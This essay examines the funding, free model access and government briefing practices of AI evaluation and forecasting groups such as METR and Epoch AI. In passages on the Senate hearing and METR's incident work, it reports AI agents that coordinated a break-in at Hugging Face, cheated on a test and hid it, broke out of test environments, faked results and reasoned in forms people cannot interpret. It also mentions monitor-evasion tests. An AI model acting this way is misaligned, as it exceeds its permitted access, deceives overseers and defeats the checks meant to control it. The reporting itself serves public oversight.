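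On one version of its website, the AI Futures Project says only that charitable donations and grants cover all its costs. On the other, it names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and mentions an unnamed "major individual donor." Private donors gave the group about twice as much as the fund did in 2025, so the public doesn't know where most of that year's reported money came from. The donor may have good reasons for privacy, but readers of *AI 2027* can't check whether this person owns a large stake in an AI company or has campaigned for or against regulating one. The group could disclose that without naming the donor.

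A list of funders can be useful even without the amounts they gave. All four research groups list the Survival and Flourishing Fund on their pages, either as a donor or as a source of recommendations to donors. This is another reason not to treat their forecasts as fully independent.

### Is free model access a form of payment?

AI companies give METR what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and companies usually charge for them. METR has disclosed this kind of support for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* mentioned that companies had provided "compute credits" for evaluation research.

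There is a good case that free tokens are a conflict of interest much like cash. If a company stopped providing them, METR would have to pay for them or do less work. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they cover some of its running costs. A company can also stop providing free tokens more quietly than it can break a contract. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected some decisions in its Frontier Risk Report. It was writing about relationships in general, but free tokens are one benefit of them.

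On the other hand, a generous supply of tokens doesn't make METR's staff richer. It mostly lets them test models more thoroughly, which can turn up more problems for the company to explain. METR also gets access from several competing companies, so it depends less on any one of them. Unreleased models have no normal price, so an evaluator that refused all special access would have to wait for each release.

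That last argument is strong for evaluations of unreleased models but much weaker for everything else. When METR's engineers use a public model to write code, METR could buy the tokens like any other customer, with donors' money if necessary. Coefficient Giving has funded this kind of expense before, with a $600,000 grant for Epoch AI's computing budget in July 2026. METR might reasonably prefer to spend its donations on staff, but then it is accepting a subsidy from the companies it assesses.

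Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, as clients do in more established industries. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and outside those contracts it accepts no grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

One advantage of a fixed fee over free tokens is that both sides know what the company owes, and the evaluator earns nothing extra by being polite. But the company can still hire someone else next time, and an evaluator that relies on fees needs them to pay salaries. METR could survive losing every AI company as a partner because it would still have its donors. Apollo Research might not survive losing all its clients, depending on how much of its income comes from them.

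Free tokens therefore seem to be a conflict of interest, but a smaller one than cash. METR could reduce it by paying for the tokens it uses in its own engineering, or at least by publishing each year what its free tokens would have cost and which companies provided them. Readers could then see whether the total was small or a large part of METR's budget.

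## Do governments see results before the public does?

Governments pay for some of this research too, and officials may want something donors seldom ask for: the findings before anyone else has them. But "briefing governments" can mean four quite different things:

| Arrangement | What officials get | Documented cases |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned private report | Analysis the public may never see | Epoch AI, for a British research agency |
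| Continuing technical advice | Answers to questions and help with methods | Epoch AI, for the British government and the EU; METR, for the EU |
| Early look | A finding the public will get later | None in Epoch AI's or METR's own accounts of their government work |
| Testimony or briefing after publication | An explanation of work that is already public | METR and the AI Futures Project, at a Senate hearing |

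An agency can pay a research group for a report that nobody else will read and still see the group's next public chart only when everyone else does. A government contract is therefore not evidence that officials see public results early, unless someone involved has said that they do.

### Epoch AI's private reports

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency that funds ambitious and risky research, commissioned Epoch AI to study trends in computing power. According to Sevilla's June 2025 account for Epoch AI, ARIA got a brief private report on its strategic questions, and Epoch AI released the data it had collected during the study.

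This is a fairly good compromise, because other researchers can reuse the data, while much of the report may interest only ARIA. Some of the analysis may also be public. On its client list, Epoch AI describes its 2025 work for ARIA as a "Data Insight on GPU generations" (GPUs are the chips that train most AI models), and it publishes Data Insights as short analyses. Epoch AI doesn't say whether ARIA saw anything before it was published.

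Epoch AI's work for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the British ministry responsible for AI policy, looks more like ongoing advice. Sevilla wrote that the two had partnered repeatedly to inform the ministry's decisions. The client list includes "consultations" for the ministry in 2024/25 and "technical consultations" in 2026 for the EU AI Office, which supervises the most capable AI models sold in Europe. Neither entry gives a topic, although many entries for other clients do.

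Epoch AI's exception for sensitive government topics appears to include details of upcoming regulation, which Sevilla wrote that it can't divulge. In such cases, Epoch AI may be withholding the government's plans rather than its own findings.

Suppose a ministry wants to regulate models trained with computing power above some limit, and asks Epoch AI how many developers each of two possible limits would cover. The counts themselves are harmless, but publishing only those two would reveal which limits the ministry was considering, and a developer could plan its next model to fall just below the lower one. Epoch AI could often avoid this by publishing counts for twenty limits, which would hide the two the ministry asked about. Sevilla gave estimates of this kind as an example of what Epoch AI might publish.

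Epoch AI was more wary of secrecy when working with AI companies. In the same account, Sevilla said Epoch AI was considering whether to test unreleased models, but worried that NDAs would stop it from sharing what it learned. He presumably saw governments differently because officials can act on a private report, and informing important decisions is part of Epoch AI's mission. That is reasonable, but it means the public can't check the quality of the advice.

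Neither Sevilla's account nor the client list mentions officials seeing Epoch AI's public work before its release. Epoch's 2022 policy of sharing some unpublished work privately would have allowed this, but doesn't show that it happened.

### METR's work with governments

METR has a contract to support the European AI Office's methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI, which should help the office make its own judgments. METR also has a partnership with the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, and lists the institute among its funders. In the United States, METR belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force and to a consortium run by the federal standards agency.

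The resources that METR has described officials using were also available to the public. In October 2025, METR published a dataset of model behavior that could spoil an evaluation. It reported soon afterwards that the AI Security Institute had used the dataset to test how reliably different monitors catch such behavior. In 2026, METR released its software for running large numbers of evaluations and said that at least one government unit, which it didn't name, would use it. METR has also advised US agencies in public. Its list of updates includes five responses to US government bodies between June 2023 and March 2025.

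METR wrote in its November 2025 progress report that its main projects would feed directly into "government risk tracking". That could mean private reports to officials, or only that officials read METR's website. METR says that governments sometimes give it non-public information, but it doesn't say that it gives them findings early. Since METR limits who may know about sensitive policy projects even among its own staff, the public might never learn of a private briefing, so METR's silence is weak evidence either way.

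AI companies, by contrast, are known to have seen METR's results early, as OpenAI did with the GPT-5 report and four companies did with the Frontier Risk Report.

Early access to METR's results could be valuable to a government because METR often tests models before their release. Its staff may know that a model is unusually capable days or weeks before officials do. In January 2025, METR argued that models can be dangerous before public deployment. If so, a government would most want the results before release. METR is least free to share them then, because an NDA would normally stop its staff from telling officials as well as journalists.

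### What senators heard in September 2026

METR published its investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face on August 26, 2026, five weeks before its president, Chris Painter, testified about the incident to a Senate subcommittee. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 AI agents in a cybersecurity test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

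METR posted the full written testimony, dated the same day, as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs also posted a copy on its hearing page, *Rogue AI* (2026). Anyone could therefore check what METR had told senators in writing.

METR requires staff to base their comments about AI companies on public information, and the excerpts METR has published contain no exception for legislators. On the day of the hearing, METR was seven weeks into its study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If Painter followed the rule, senators had to wait until November for the results, as the public did.

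Kokotajlo testified at the same hearing and posted his opening remarks two days later. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he gave about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Six weeks after the hearing, his team issued its 2027 forecast, mainly because of METR's new report on Anthropic. By then, a senator who relied on the hearing would have had an outdated forecast, so officials may need regular updates more than an early copy.

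Kokotajlo also asked the government to intervene. He suggested, for example, cutting the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research and development from about half to 10%. Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations. Showing officials results early would require more caution if a group did make recommendations, because officials would hear its argument before anyone could answer it.

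The AI Futures Project also meets officials in its private role-playing exercises. A player could hear a forecast there before it is published, but the exercises alone don't show that anyone has.

It is similarly hard to know what senators learn in closed meetings. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* announced a one-hour session for senators of both parties on September 16. The planned speakers were Cotra, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark. The article called Cotra an independent researcher, though METR lists her among its technical staff. METR's report on Hugging Face had been public for three weeks by the planned date, so she could have given a full briefing without revealing anything new, but the public couldn't tell whether any speaker went further.

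Officials may not hear of a finding until long after researchers publish it. At the September 30 hearing, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. He answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

There is less evidence about how Open Philanthropy and AI Impacts deal with officials. Cotra shared her 2020 draft with everyone at once, except for the people who had already commented on it. Karnofsky's 2016 plan to share more with trusted people would have allowed private conversations with officials, but it isn't evidence that any took place. Grace has said she prefers publishing to circulating work privately, which suggests that AI Impacts would be unlikely to tell officials first.

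### Who should hear first?

METR has addressed the closely related question of what AI companies should disclose about their own models. In October 2024, the US Department of Commerce was considering a rule that would make companies report to the government on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters, whether or not they made the same information public. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) supported the proposal because it would give the government "critical visibility" into training plans, safety test results and security measures.

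METR addressed the subject again in June 2025, in a post on what companies should share about the risks of their most advanced models. Companies can share this information with four tiers of audience: the public, governments, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries. A company may reveal more if it can choose among these tiers than if it has to tell everyone or no one.

Suppose a company discovers that its model can disable a monitoring tool that many other companies use. It could tell the public that it had found a serious weakness and tell a government agency which tool the model can disable. Outside researchers could get enough detail to repeat the test. An intermediary could read the raw records and confirm that the company's public description was fair.

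METR already does some of this intermediary work. Companies told it privately about some of the AI misbehavior it analyzed for the Frontier Risk Report. When The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wanted companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

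These proposals concern what companies know, but the same tiers could apply to findings from METR or Epoch AI. The best argument for telling governments first is that they get time to prepare. If METR found that AI agents could break into hospital networks, publishing immediately would inform attackers and defenders at the same time, while a month's notice might let hospitals fix the worst weaknesses. Governments can also learn things privately that nobody would otherwise release. Liu reported that at the Senate hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that policymakers don't know how many AI incidents occur because many may never become public.

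But early access is useful only if officials can act on it. An official who learns a week early that AI time horizons are doubling every six months instead of seven can do very little in that week.

An organization that tells governments first also has to choose which governments to tell. The government clients that Epoch AI and METR list are British and European. If either group told those clients first, officials in Washington would learn later than those in London or Brussels, and people elsewhere might reasonably suspect that the clients had paid for early access. Early readers could also leak a result, trade shares in AI companies or press for softer wording. The risk of pressure over wording is greater when the reader is also a funder, as the AI Security Institute is for METR.

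The most serious objection is that outsiders cannot check a private finding before it influences a decision. An official given FrontierMath scores privately, without the benchmark's methods or later corrections, would have had little chance of learning that many problems contained errors.

Kokotajlo told senators that OpenAI had allowed METR to investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. Critics can point out such limits once a report is public, but an official who reads it before then may give it too much weight.

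A channel open only to governments would also leave out the independent scientists whom Cotra wants to involve, unless officials brought in outside experts.

Researchers therefore have a strong reason to tell governments first when officials can act against an immediate danger, such as an attack in progress, but only a weak reason for forecasts and routine test scores. Even in an emergency, they could later publish what they had told officials and when. METR already does this for companies, as in the Frontier Risk Report. It could also state in every report which governments, if any, had seen it before publication. If some reports left this out, readers would draw their own conclusions.
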